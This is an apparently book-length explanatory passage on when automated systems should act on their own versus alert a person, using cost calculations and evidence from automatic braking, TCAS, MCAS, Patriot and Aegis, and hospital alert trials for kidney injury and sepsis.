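Suppose a needless shutdown costs 100, a technician's check costs 1, the delay from checking costs 20 if the failure is real, and a missed failure costs 1,000. The technician confirms 5% of false alerts and dismisses 10% of real failures. If p is the probability that the failure is real, acting at once is cheaper than alerting the technician when 95(1 − p) is less than 1 + 120p, which means p is above about 0.44.

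A person should check the pump software's alerts, because only about 4.3% of them are true. Checking would cost about 11 per alert, compared with about 96 for acting on every alert. Doing nothing would cost about 43 per alert, because each true alert would lead to a failure that costs 1,000. At these costs, doing nothing is cheapest only when fewer than about 0.7% of alerts are true.

The break-even point moves a long way when the costs or the person's accuracy change.

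| Change from the example | Break-even p |
|---|---|
| None | 44% |
| A check costs 20 instead of 1 | 35% |
| The person confirms half of the false alerts instead of 5% | 29% |
| The person dismisses half of the real events instead of 10% | 15% |
| Any delay does as much harm as a miss (D = 1,000, m = 0) | 9% |
| A needless action costs 1,000 instead of 100 | 89% |

Making the check 20 times as expensive has less effect on whether a system should act without waiting than making the checker less accurate or the event more urgent. Acting on alerts that are mostly false can therefore be right when there is no time to check and a needless action does little damage. If a needless action does enough damage, acting can be wrong even when 80% of alerts are true.

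The designer can often lower F by choosing a milder action. If the software is wrong, slowing a pump for ten minutes while a technician walks over does less damage than shutting down the production line.

### When the system's estimate of p is out of date

Suppose the plant allows automatic shutdown only for high-scoring alerts, 60% of which are true. That is above the break-even point, so the rule is sound. Then vibration from nearby construction adds noise, and false alerts with high scores rise from four a day to 24.

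| | True alerts per day | False alerts per day | p | Daily cost of acting at once | Daily cost of checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 6 | 4 | 60% | 400 | 750 |
| After | 6 | 24 | 20% | 2,400 | 870 |

The cost of acting at once rises sixfold, while the cost of checking rises only 16%, because the technician stops most of the needless shutdowns. Software still using a p of 60% calculates that acting on 30 alerts costs 1,200 and checking them costs 2,250, so it keeps shutting pumps down. This costs about 1,500 a day more than checking would.

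The plant can bring back the technician before it is certain of a change. Both costs change linearly with p, so only the average value of p matters for the next alert. If the plant considers 60% and 20% equally likely, the average is 40%, which is just below the break-even point, so a person should check.

This assumes that the noise doesn't affect the technician. If the technician judges by the same vibration display and now confirms half of the false alerts, the break-even point falls to 29%, and checking is still cheaper when p is 20%. If the technician confirms 90% of them, the break-even point falls to 7%, and acting at once becomes cheaper. That is a reason to give the technician better evidence, because automatic shutdown would still cost six times as much as before the noise.

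Keeping p up to date is harder when the system acts by itself, because a successful action can look the same as a needless one. If the system stops a pump, somebody has to open the pump to find out whether it was about to fail. If a car brakes by itself and there is no collision, it may be impossible to know whether the driver would have braked in time.

### Collision warnings and automatic braking in cars

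Many cars have both forward collision warning, which sounds an alarm when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead, and automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes if the driver has not. At 62 mph (100 km/h), a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond travels about 42 metres before braking, and then needs nearly 50 metres more to stop on a dry road. Delay can therefore be as harmful as a miss, and by the calculation above even a fairly doubtful alert may justify braking.

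Crash records support this. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) pools data from carmakers and NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. In *Real-World Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2020 Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, a study for the partnership, Aukema, Berman and colleagues linked equipment records for 47 million vehicles to police crash reports from 13 states. They estimated how much each system reduced crashes in which a car hit the vehicle ahead.

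| Equipment | All such crashes | Crashes with an injury |
|---|---|---|
| Warning only | 16% fewer (13–20%) | 19% fewer (13–25%) |
| Warning and automatic braking | 49% fewer (48–50%) | 53% fewer (51–54%) |

Of every 100 crashes that would happen without either system, 84 still happen with a warning alone and 51 with both a warning and automatic braking. Adding automatic braking therefore seems to prevent about 39% of the crashes that a warning alone does not.

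Newer figures are similar but don't compare the two designs. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) covers 98 million vehicles and crashes in 16 states. Cars with automatic braking had 49.1% fewer front-to-rear crashes overall, 55.3% fewer with a moderate or worse injury, and 41.8% fewer with a serious or fatal one. The smaller effect on the worst crashes may reflect their higher speeds, which leave less time to brake. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) reports that the effect grew as the technology improved, from 46% in model years 2015–2017 to 52% in 2021–2023. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports a 57% reduction in injury crashes with automatic braking for General Motors cars from model years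 2020–2024.

These percentages apply only to crashes that the system could prevent. Insurance claims also cover many other kinds of crash, so they fall by less. Mazda (2026) reports an insurance industry study of its own cars, in which the basic warning and braking package reduced claims for damage to other people's property by 13%.

The comparison between warning and braking is less certain than the narrow confidence intervals suggest. Every car with automatic braking in the PARTS data also had a warning, so the effect of braking alone is unknown. PARTS has stopped analysing cars with only a warning separately, because few newer models are built that way. The records show what the factory installed, but not whether the driver had switched it off. Newer cars also have fewer crashes for other reasons, so PARTS had to subtract an estimate of that effect for model years from 2020 onwards.

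The method could also overstate the benefit of automatic braking if sudden braking causes drivers behind to hit the car. PARTS has no reliable record of how far each car travels, so it compares the number of times cars hit the vehicle ahead with the number of times similar cars are hit from behind. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit others 1,000 times and are hit 1,000 times, while cars with it hit others 500 times and are hit 1,000 times. The estimated reduction is 50%. If sudden automatic braking caused drivers behind to hit those cars another 100 times, the estimate would rise to 55%. PARTS defends its choice of comparison by citing research that checked it against miles travelled, but no one can rule out this problem from the crash figures alone.

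Lane departure systems show a similar difference. In the PARTS injury study, cars that only warned of drifting out of the lane did not have significantly fewer crashes in which a single car left the road. Cars that also steered back towards the lane had 5.3% fewer of these crashes, and 9.2% fewer that caused a moderate or worse injury. The benefit of acting is much smaller than with braking, perhaps because gentle steering cannot correct a car that leaves the road at speed.

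### Needless braking

Braking needlessly may only startle the driver, but it can also cause a crash if another vehicle is close behind. The best field evidence on how often systems brake needlessly comes from a year-long study for NHTSA, in which 169 drivers covered more than three million miles in 150 trucks fitted with warnings and automatic braking. The trucks had no rear-end crashes of the kind these systems should prevent. Transport Topics' *Collision Avoidance Systems Succeed in NHTSA Field Test* quotes the finding that the trucks sometimes braked for no reason, but for a much shorter time on average than in other activations.

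The absence of crashes is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were no trucks without the system for comparison. If ordinary trucks had one such crash every three million miles on average, a fleet of them would still have a 37% chance of covering three million miles without one.

Some needless braking lasts longer. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* describes a federal investigation that NHTSA opened in 2023, after 18 complaints that certain Freightliner trucks had braked with no obstacle ahead. Some had stopped completely in a traffic lane. Truck drivers also reported that the shadow of a bridge or a guardrail on a bend had triggered braking. The complaints show that F is occasionally large, but they don't give a rate, because nobody knows how many such events went unreported.

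Carmakers and regulators disagree about how much automatic braking to require. In 2016, 20 carmakers agreed to fit systems that met a modest standard. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis crosses the finish line as heavy-duty trucks finally get standard AEB*, a system could qualify by cutting speed by 10 mph in a test at either 12 or 25 mph. A 2024 NHTSA rule is much stricter. According to National Law Review's *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, cars must avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 mph, brake for imminent collisions with vehicles at up to 90 mph, and detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. NHTSA estimates that the rule would save at least 360 lives a year.

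The distance needed to stop grows with the square of speed, so a car travelling at 62 mph needs about six times as much room as one at 25 mph. To avoid a collision completely at the higher speed, the system must brake earlier, when the driver might still be about to brake or change lanes, so more of its interventions will be unnecessary. Boursorama's *Les États-Unis proposent d'accorder aux constructeurs automobiles jusqu'en 2031*, a translated Reuters report, says the car industry's main US lobby group predicts that the rule in its present form would make cars brake unpredictably and confuse drivers. The group has an interest in this forecast because it is suing to block the rule, but the longer stopping distances support some of its concern.

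NHTSA has partly accepted that the technology is not ready. In November 2026 it proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031, and CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Proposes Two-Year Extension of Automatic Emergency Braking Deadline* (2026) reports that the agency cited tests in which current systems struggled at high speed and in low light. Aukema and colleagues had found that automatic braking works well even in poor weather and light. Both findings can be true because they rest on different measures. Aukema and colleagues used crash data to compare cars with and without the systems, while the new standard requires a system to avoid the collision completely, so a system that prevents half of all such crashes can be well worth having and still fail.

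### Traffic advisories and resolution advisories

Pilots have more time than drivers, but often too little to diagnose the situation themselves. In TCAS, the aircraft collision avoidance system described earlier, a traffic advisory is only an alert, but a resolution advisory is an instruction to climb or descend that pilots should normally follow at once. Their main job is then to carry out the system's decision.

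Pilots do not always follow instructions from a collision avoidance system. *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007) reports how pilots near Boston responded to instructions to climb. Only 13% started within five seconds and reached a climb rate of 1,500 feet a minute, as the system's designers had assumed pilots would. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too gently, and 24% moved in the opposite direction. Some of that 24% had probably seen the other aircraft and decided that they did not need to climb.

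That decision may often be correct, but it can be more dangerous than ignoring an alert. TCAS coordinates the advisories for two aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends. In 2002, a passenger jet and a cargo jet approached each other over Überlingen in Germany. The passenger crew received a TCAS advisory to climb, but they followed an air traffic controller who had told them to descend. The cargo crew followed their own advisory and also descended. The aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board. In the cost rule, a person who overrules a true alert loses only the benefit of the action. Here, the pilots' choice also kept the other crew's correct response from working.

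Airbus has since developed an autopilot mode that flies the resolution advisory, although the pilot can still disconnect it. This should eliminate most responses that are slow or opposite to the advisory, but an incorrect advisory also takes effect sooner.

We can't measure the value of resolution advisories by comparing encounters that had one with encounters that had only a traffic advisory. TCAS issues a resolution advisory only if the danger persists, so the encounters that had one were more dangerous from the start. Compliance rates have a similar problem, because pilots are more likely to disregard an advisory when they can see there is little risk. A 24% rate of responses opposite to the advisory over a busy airport in clear weather may not apply to two aircraft meeting in cloud.

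### Ground-proximity warnings and automatic recovery

When an aircraft is about to fly into terrain, a ground-proximity system warns the pilot to pull up, but the warning works only if the pilot can respond. Fighter pilots sometimes can't, because a hard turn has drained the blood from their brain and knocked them out, or because they have lost track of which way is up. An unconscious pilot is certain to miss a real event, so m is 1. With the other figures from the pump example, the break-even point is then only about 8%.

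The US Air Force began fitting an automatic recovery system to its F-16 fighters in 2014. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it recovered now, and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. When the aircraft is almost too low to recover, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. In 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness over Arizona and his aircraft dived. His instructor was calling on him to recover when the system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

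The designers ranked avoiding harm first, not interfering with the pilot second and preventing collisions third. The system therefore acts as late as it can, when a conscious pilot who intended to recover would already have done so. Acting late keeps p high. The recovery lasts a few seconds and the pilot can override it, which keeps F low in most situations. But acting late also leaves little margin for error, so a wrong map or a wrong estimate of the aircraft's position could cause a needless manoeuvre or prevent a necessary one.

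The Air Force credits the system with saving more than ten pilots, but that number has no comparison group, and some of those pilots might have recovered without it. The claim is most convincing for pilots who were unconscious, because a warning could not have helped them. Airline pilots rarely lose consciousness, and they fly in pairs. Their ground-proximity warnings may work well enough, and a hard automatic pull-up could injure passengers who are not wearing seat belts. The success of automatic recovery in fighters is therefore weak evidence that airliners need it.

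### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX also acted without waiting for the pilots, but it could do so on bad data from a single sensor. Boeing added MCAS to help keep the aircraft stable and out of a stall. It used one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the wing meets the air. If the reading was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal surface of the tail to push the nose down.

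On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesian investigators concluded that a repair shop had probably miscalibrated it. MCAS pushed the nose down, the pilots countered with the trim switches, and after a few seconds MCAS pushed the nose down again. The crew countered it more than 20 times before they lost control. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019 after a sensor failure also activated MCAS. The two crashes killed 346 people.

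More readings from the same sensor could not have corrected the fault, which was a kind of drift, but comparing the two sensors would have revealed it immediately. MCAS also did not use the pilots' response as evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that MCAS initially estimates a 90% chance of a stall, and that pilots oppose 90% of needless activations but only 10% of necessary ones. The estimate should fall to 50% after one opposed activation and to 10% after two, if the pilots' second response is independent of their first. Acting on the same reading 20 times makes sense only if the pilots' actions carry no information about whether the plane is stalling.

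Boeing underestimated F in the cost rule because it relied on the pilots to limit the damage from a false activation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) cites a review by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which found that pilots did not respond as Boeing's hazard ratings had assumed. The NTSB also noted that Boeing had tested false activations in a simulator without reproducing the sensor failure. In a real failure, the pilots had to diagnose the problem while dealing with a shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude.

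The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. Pilots could therefore stop MCAS, but not every crew could be relied on to work out how. Kahn and colleagues also criticise Boeing for not explaining the change properly to pilots, which departed from its stated principle of designing for pilots' past training and experience.

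Boeing's redesign of MCAS changed how the system acts more than how it detects stalls. MCAS now compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree. It acts only once for each high reading and cannot push the nose down further than pilots can counter with the control column. These changes make needless actions less frequent and less harmful.

Switching off when sensors disagree is also risky. When ice disrupted the airspeed readings on Air France flight 447, the autopilot disconnected and left the crew to fly the aircraft. According to Kahn and colleagues, the flight management system presented so many alerts that it was extremely difficult to recognise what was happening, and the crew stalled the aircraft. A system that stops acting on doubtful data has to leave the person able to understand the situation, which is hardest when the handover is sudden, it is night, and the crew seldom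 fly by hand.

Aircraft manufacturers also differ on whether the pilot can overrule the system. Airbus builds in hard limits that the pilot normally cannot exceed, while Boeing traditionally gives warnings that the pilot can override. Kahn and colleagues judge both approaches workable when the manufacturer applies them consistently and pilots understand them. They cite both companies' good safety records, but those records do not show which approach is better when a sensor fails.

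### Patriot and Aegis

Who makes the decision depends on more than how automated a system is. Kahn and colleagues compare two American air-defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both track aircraft and missiles by radar and can identify a threat and fire at it without human input, although an operator can stop them. Both also have modes in which a person identifies each target or decides whether to fire.

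The two services used these modes differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because operators have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each aircraft, even when Aegis could do so automatically. Navy training manuals warned that the identification equipment might be faulty.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. It mistook two coalition aircraft for threats, and three people died. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found in a review that both people and machines had contributed, and considered the system's operating procedures, displays and software poorly suited to the mission. Critics said the training emphasised rote drills over judgement. In some of the incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode, and a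 person confirmed the wrong target.

The cost rule explains why that confirmation gave so little protection. If operators confirm nearly every false alert, f is close to 1, and the check adds delay while preventing almost no needless actions. If an organisation adds a human approval step without giving the person time, evidence and training, its system is in practice automatic.

The base rate had also changed. The procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack, in which most threatening tracks would be real, but the Defense Science Board counted only nine Patriot engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition aircraft flights. With so many friendly aircraft flying, even a very small chance of misidentifying each one made a tragedy likely, and p for an apparent threat was much lower than operators had learned to expect.

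More human control did not prevent a disaster with Aegis. In 1988, the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues say that Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were fighting Iranian boats at the time, reported a descending military aircraft. Intelligence had warned of an attack, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

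These cases cannot show which service had the safer procedures. They happened 15 years apart, in different wars and against different threats, and there are no figures for how many correct decisions each system made in similar conditions. Navy procedures might have been too slow against the missiles that Patriot faced, and Army procedures might have done better on the Vincennes, where the machine's information was correct. In both services, people's ability to judge the evidence under pressure mattered as much as their formal authority to decide.

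## What have hospital trials of alerts and recommendations found?

Hospitals can choose at random which patients' doctors see a system's output, which allows a fairer comparison than the Patriot and Aegis cases do. Researchers have done this several times for acute kidney injury, an abrupt loss of kidney function. One group at Yale has tested both alerts and recommendations.

One research group ran three trials in hospital patients with acute kidney injury. *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up that told clinicians only that a patient had the condition. *A randomized clinical trial assessing the effect of automated medication-targeted alerts* (Wilson, Yamamoto and colleagues, 2023) tested a pop-up that also named drugs to reconsider. *Early, individualized recommendations for hospitalized patients with acute kidney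 injury* (Aklilu, Menez and colleagues, 2024) tested recommendations that a physician and a pharmacist wrote for each patient. The main outcome in all three trials was whether the patient died, needed dialysis or reached a more severe stage of kidney injury within 14 days.

| Trial | What clinicians received | Patients | Change in care | Main outcome, with and without | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
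|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and colleagues, 2021 | An alert | 6,030 | 38.4% of patients had a fluid drip ordered, instead of 34.8% | 21.3% and 20.9% | Relative risk 1.02 (0.93 to 1.13) |
| Wilson and colleagues, 2023 | An alert naming drugs | 5,060 | Doctors stopped a named drug for 61.1% of patients, instead of 55.9% | 23.1% and 25.3% | Relative risk 0.92 (0.83 to 1.01) |
| Aklilu and colleagues, 2024 | Individual recommendations | 4,003 | Clinicians carried out 33.8% of recommendations, instead of 24.3% | 19.8% and 18.4% | 1.4 points higher (1.1 lower to 3.8 higher) |

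Clinicians changed what they did in all three trials, but none of the trials found a significant difference in the main outcome.

### An alert that was nearly always right

About 15% of hospital patients develop acute kidney injury. It causes no symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of cases. A computer can detect it easily because it is usually defined as a rise in creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood. The 2021 alert appeared whenever a clinician opened the record of a patient whose creatinine had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours or by 50% within a week. It linked to a menu of tests but did not identify which ones the patient needed. For patients in the comparison group, the software logged the alert without showing it.

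False alarms cannot explain why this alert failed to help. Only 11 of the 6,030 patients turned out not to have the condition, all because of laboratory errors. The alert's precision was therefore 99.8%, compared with 4.3% for the pump software. However, it was repetitive, firing about 38 times per patient (226,316 times in total), counting silent alerts.

Clinicians noticed the alert but changed little about patients' care. They recorded a diagnosis of acute kidney injury for 70% of patients in the alert group, compared with 63% in the group without alerts, and ordered slightly more urine tests and fluids. They consulted kidney specialists equally often in both groups. Acute kidney injury has many causes and no proven general treatment, so a doctor who learns of it still has to work out what to do.

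At the two non-teaching hospitals, the alert may have done harm. Among the 765 patients there, 15.6% of the alert group died within 14 days, compared with 8.6% of the others (relative risk 1.82, 95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.72). The 8.6% does not seem unusually low, because the death rate at these hospitals was the same two years earlier. At the four teaching hospitals, deaths were slightly but not significantly less common with the alert.

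Wilson and colleagues could not find out how the alert might have caused these deaths. Extra fluids, drug exposure, specialist consultations and the number of other alerts did not explain them. The alert may have distracted staff from something more important, or pushed them to act when no action was needed. The researchers had planned to compare hospitals, but grouped them by teaching status only after seeing the results. The difference also rests on only 92 deaths, so they treat it as a hypothesis. The finding is still a good reason to test alerts before installing them, especially since the ethics boards had waived patients' consent on the grounds that an alert posed minimal risk.

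### Naming the drugs

The 2023 trial included patients with acute kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood-pressure drugs, or proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The pop-up listed the patient's own drugs from these groups, showed the creatinine trend and linked to the screen for stopping them. The ethics board had limited how firmly it could recommend stopping the drugs, so the message was only to "consider" whether they were still needed, which put it somewhere between an alert and a recommendation as defined earlier.

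| Drug | Stopped within a day, with alert | Stopped within a day, without | Evidence for stopping it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 82% | 79% | Guidelines strongly recommend it |
| Blood-pressure drugs | 71% | 62% | Experts disagree |
| Proton pump inhibitors | 22% | 17% | Guidelines do not address it |

The alert made little difference to the use of painkillers, the drugs with the strongest medical case for stopping, because most doctors were already stopping them. It made more difference to the other two kinds of drug, but nobody knew whether stopping those would help. A recommendation can benefit patients only if it changes what a doctor does and the new action is better than the old one.

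Patients taking proton pump inhibitors did seem to benefit. Among them, 27% of the alert group had the main outcome, compared with 31% of the others (relative risk 0.88, 0.79 to 0.98). But stopping the drug cannot explain most of this difference. The alert led doctors to stop it for only about five more patients in every 100. At a risk of 31%, this could have prevented only one or two outcomes, but the alert group had four fewer per 100 patients. In the trial's own analysis, stopping the drug accounted for about 11% of the benefit (confidence interval 3% to 45%). The rest may have come from other changes in care or from chance.

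Nobody has found out whether the possible harm at non-teaching hospitals was real. Wilson and colleagues planned to add the same two hospitals to the 2023 trial after an initial safety check at the teaching hospitals. That check found no sign of harm, but the ethics board still refused to let the two hospitals join.

### Advice from a specialist team

In Newswise's *Yale study explores kidney team impact on acute injury care*, Perry Wilson, who led the first two trials, says the reason for the third was his suspicion that doctors did not know which tests and treatments to start with. In that trial, the computer alerted a physician and a pharmacist instead of the doctors treating the patient. The pair studied the patient's record and wrote a note within an hour.

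The team wrote a note for every patient before the software chose at random which notes to deliver. Even without reading the notes, doctors carried out 24.3% of the undelivered recommendations within a day, because they had the same ideas. Delivering the notes raised this to 33.8%, a difference of 9.5 percentage points (8.1 to 11.0), or about one extra action for every three patients.

A change that small would have been hard to detect in patients' outcomes even if the advice was excellent. If following all of the advice prevented a third of bad outcomes, the rate would fall from 18.4% to 12.3%. Following an extra 9.5% of it would then lower the rate by only about 0.6 percentage points, assuming the benefit is proportional to how much of the advice doctors follow. The trial's confidence interval extended about 2.5 points on either side of the estimate. The result therefore shows that delivering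 such notes did not help much, but not whether the advice was good.

The trial reported in Healio's *Kidney care recommendations not alerts increased best practices for hospitalized adults* (2024) did not compare recommendations with alerts, although the headline favours recommendations. It had no group whose doctors received only an alert. The plain alert of 2021 had also increased some recommended practices, including urine tests.

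### Predicting the injury before it happens

All three Yale trials began after creatinine had risen, when some damage was already done. In *Early Nephrology Consultation and Acute Kidney Injury in Hospitalized Patients*, Churpek, Fatima and colleagues (2026) tried to act earlier, using a machine-learning score to find 180 patients at one Chicago hospital who were at risk of acute kidney injury but did not yet have it. Within six hours, a kidney specialist examined half of them, wrote structured recommendations and spoke to the doctors in charge.

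The score worked about as well as its developers expected. At the threshold they used, they expected 12% of patients to develop moderate or severe kidney injury, and 16% did. But early consultation did not prevent kidney injury, which developed to some degree in 42% of patients who had one and 36% of the others in the week after enrolment. The peak rise in creatinine, the main outcome, was 0.08 mg/dL greater with early consultation, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.06 to 0.22 if calculated from the reported standard error. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit for rarer outcomes such as dialysis.

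Doctors fully carried out 41% of the early recommendations on drugs, fluids and blood pressure support, compared with 68% in the other group, where specialists came only after a problem had appeared. The 68% comes from only seven patients, and they were sicker. Still, the difference makes sense, because a doctor may reasonably hesitate to stop a drug the patient needs for something else if five in six patients with a high score will never develop serious kidney injury.

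Early action did help in the BigpAK-2 trial (Zarbock and colleagues, 2025), which Churpek and colleagues describe. A urine test identified 1,180 surgical patients at high risk, and a set of standard preventive measures reduced moderate or severe kidney injury from 22.3% to 14.4%. If the two groups were equally large, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction is roughly 3.5 to 12 percentage points. Patients in the treatment group received the full set of measures 47% of the time, compared with 5% in usual care. This was a much larger change in care than in any of the Yale trials, although the patients and treatments also differed.

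Adding a set of measures to an alert does not guarantee better outcomes for patients. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, tested this combination in a randomised trial of 2,208 patients who developed kidney injury in hospital. Doctors intervened and recorded the diagnosis more often, but kidney function and other outcomes did not improve. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, reviewed 13 studies with 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths with alerts. They found less progression to severe injury but more dialysis, so it is unclear whether patients were better off.

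### Why the kidney trials do not settle the choice of design

Outcomes in the Yale trials did not improve steadily from the bare alert to expert advice, since the middle trial had the most favourable outcome. The differences between the trials may be due to chance. Dividing the relative risk of the 2023 trial by that of the 2021 trial suggests that naming drugs reduced bad outcomes by a further 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a 21% reduction to a 4% increase. The 2023 trial also took place only in teaching hospitals, and its advantage shrinks to about 5% when it is compared with the 2021 result for teaching hospitals alone (a relative risk of 0.97).

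The trials differed in other ways too. The second enrolled only patients on certain drugs and ran during the pandemic, when patients were sicker. In the third, the advice came from people who had read the patient's record, so a better result could have been due to their expertise rather than to the use of recommendations. Each trial compared its design with usual care, not with another design.

A direct test would randomly assign similar patients to an alert alone or to the same alert with a recommendation. It would need about 6,300 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in bad outcomes from 21% to 19%. None of the Yale trials enrolled that many patients across all its groups.

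### Predicting sepsis

Sepsis is harder to detect than kidney injury because no single blood test defines it. Hospitals therefore rely on models that combine many measurements, such as the Epic Sepsis Model. Alerts from that model rose sharply at the start of the pandemic.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its AUC was only 0.63, according to a summary by one of the researchers. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reported a hit rate of 33%, a false-alarm rate of 17% and a precision of 12% at the hospital's threshold. The hit and false-alarm rates give a d′ of about 0.5. Under the model of aided decisions described earlier,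 even ideal use of such an aid would raise a person's d′ only from 1 to about 1.08.

The model also gave staff little new information. In the researchers' words, it "identifies only 7% of patients with sepsis who were missed by a clinician", which could mean 7% of the missed patients or 7% of all patients with sepsis. On either reading, clinicians had already recognised at least 26 of every 33 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged.

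Epic, the developer, had reported much better results, and part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, the study's senior author, said Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes. His team used clinical criteria from US public health and Medicare authorities. Results also differ between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that outside tests of the first version produced AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

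The second version did better at every hospital system that compared the two. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) reported AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 for the first version and 0.82 to 0.92 for the second. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the second version flagged had sepsis. But the score needed to catch 60% was 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many more patients than it expected.

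Precision also depends on how soon staff expect sepsis to follow an alert. If a nurse takes a high score to mean that sepsis will begin within four hours, only 2% to 4% of high scores are correct, and staff would have to evaluate between 24 and 69 of them to find one case. Precision is much higher when measured over the whole hospital stay, but a warning that sepsis may develop next week gives a doctor little to act on today.

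### Why an accurate prediction may not change care

A prediction helps a patient only if staff receive it before they recognise the problem themselves, they act on it, and acting early makes a difference. The first Epic model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alert triggered by the order comes too late to inform that decision, even though including the orders improves the model's score on old records.

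The second version more often alerted before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis, such as an order for antibiotics or a blood culture. In the cases it caught, its lead was typically 1.4 to 7.1 hours, depending on the hospital system. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in deaths. These figures allow a rough estimate of what a good alert could achieve.

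Suppose 10% of patients with sepsis die, the model catches 60% of cases, and each alert leads to treatment three hours sooner. If the link between delay and death is causal, the alert prevents about one death for every 150 patients with sepsis. If staff treat only a third of the flagged patients sooner, it prevents about one for every 450. That benefit is worthwhile for a common and deadly condition, but a small trial would miss it. The estimate leaves out any harm to patients without sepsis who receive antibiotics because of a false alert.

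The best-known evidence that a machine-learning sepsis alert saves lives is an observational study by Adams and colleagues (2022) of a system called TREWS. According to the review *Transforming sepsis management*, the study covered about 590,000 patients in five hospitals, and the alerts had a precision of about 27%. Clinicians were asked to evaluate each alert and record whether they agreed. Among patients with sepsis whom the system flagged before treatment, deaths were less common when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours.

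Prompt confirmation may have saved some of these patients, but clinicians may also have found it easier to confirm cases promptly when the patient was likely to survive anyway. Suppose half of the patients have obvious sepsis and a 10% risk of death, and half have a confusing mixture of illnesses and a 20% risk. Clinicians promptly confirm 70% of the obvious cases and 40% of the confusing ones. Even if prompt confirmation had no effect on survival, 13.6% of the promptly confirmed patients would die, compared with 16.7% of the others. Adams and colleagues adjusted for many differences between patients, but only for those the hospitals had recorded.

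*Electronic Sepsis Screening Among Patients Admitted to Hospital Wards* (Arabi and colleagues, 2024), a later randomised trial, gives stronger support to sepsis alerts. Wards in five Saudi hospitals switched on an alert in random order. The alert used a simple score based on breathing, blood pressure and alertness, with no machine learning. Staff ordered more blood tests and fluids, and the adjusted risk of dying in hospital within 90 days fell. A simple alert can therefore help when staff know how to respond to it, even though the nearly perfect kidney alert of 2021 did not help.

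### Alerts during emergency calls

Emergency dispatchers have even less time than hospital staff, because a person whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes. *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services* (Blomberg et al., 2021) tested software that analyzed emergency calls in Copenhagen. When the software detected a possible cardiac arrest, it alerted the dispatcher in a randomly chosen half of the cases.

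The alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests. The software alone had a higher hit rate than dispatchers working without it, but also many more false alarms, and dispatchers already recognised most cardiac arrests. Dispatchers may have given good alerts too little weight, as people did in many of the laboratory experiments, in which case training could help. Or the software may have recognised mostly the same cardiac arrests as the dispatchers, leaving little to gain. Either way, the software's hit rate alone would have been a poor guide to how much it would help dispatchers.

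### Breast screening and sleep scoring

Breast screening has used both prompts and a form of deferral. Older software prompts radiologists by marking suspicious spots on a scan, and leaves the decision to them. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared US scans that radiologists had read with and without such software, and found no improvement in accuracy. In Kunar's laboratory experiments, people who saw the marks straight away were easily misled when the software marked the wrong place, which suggests one possible reason.

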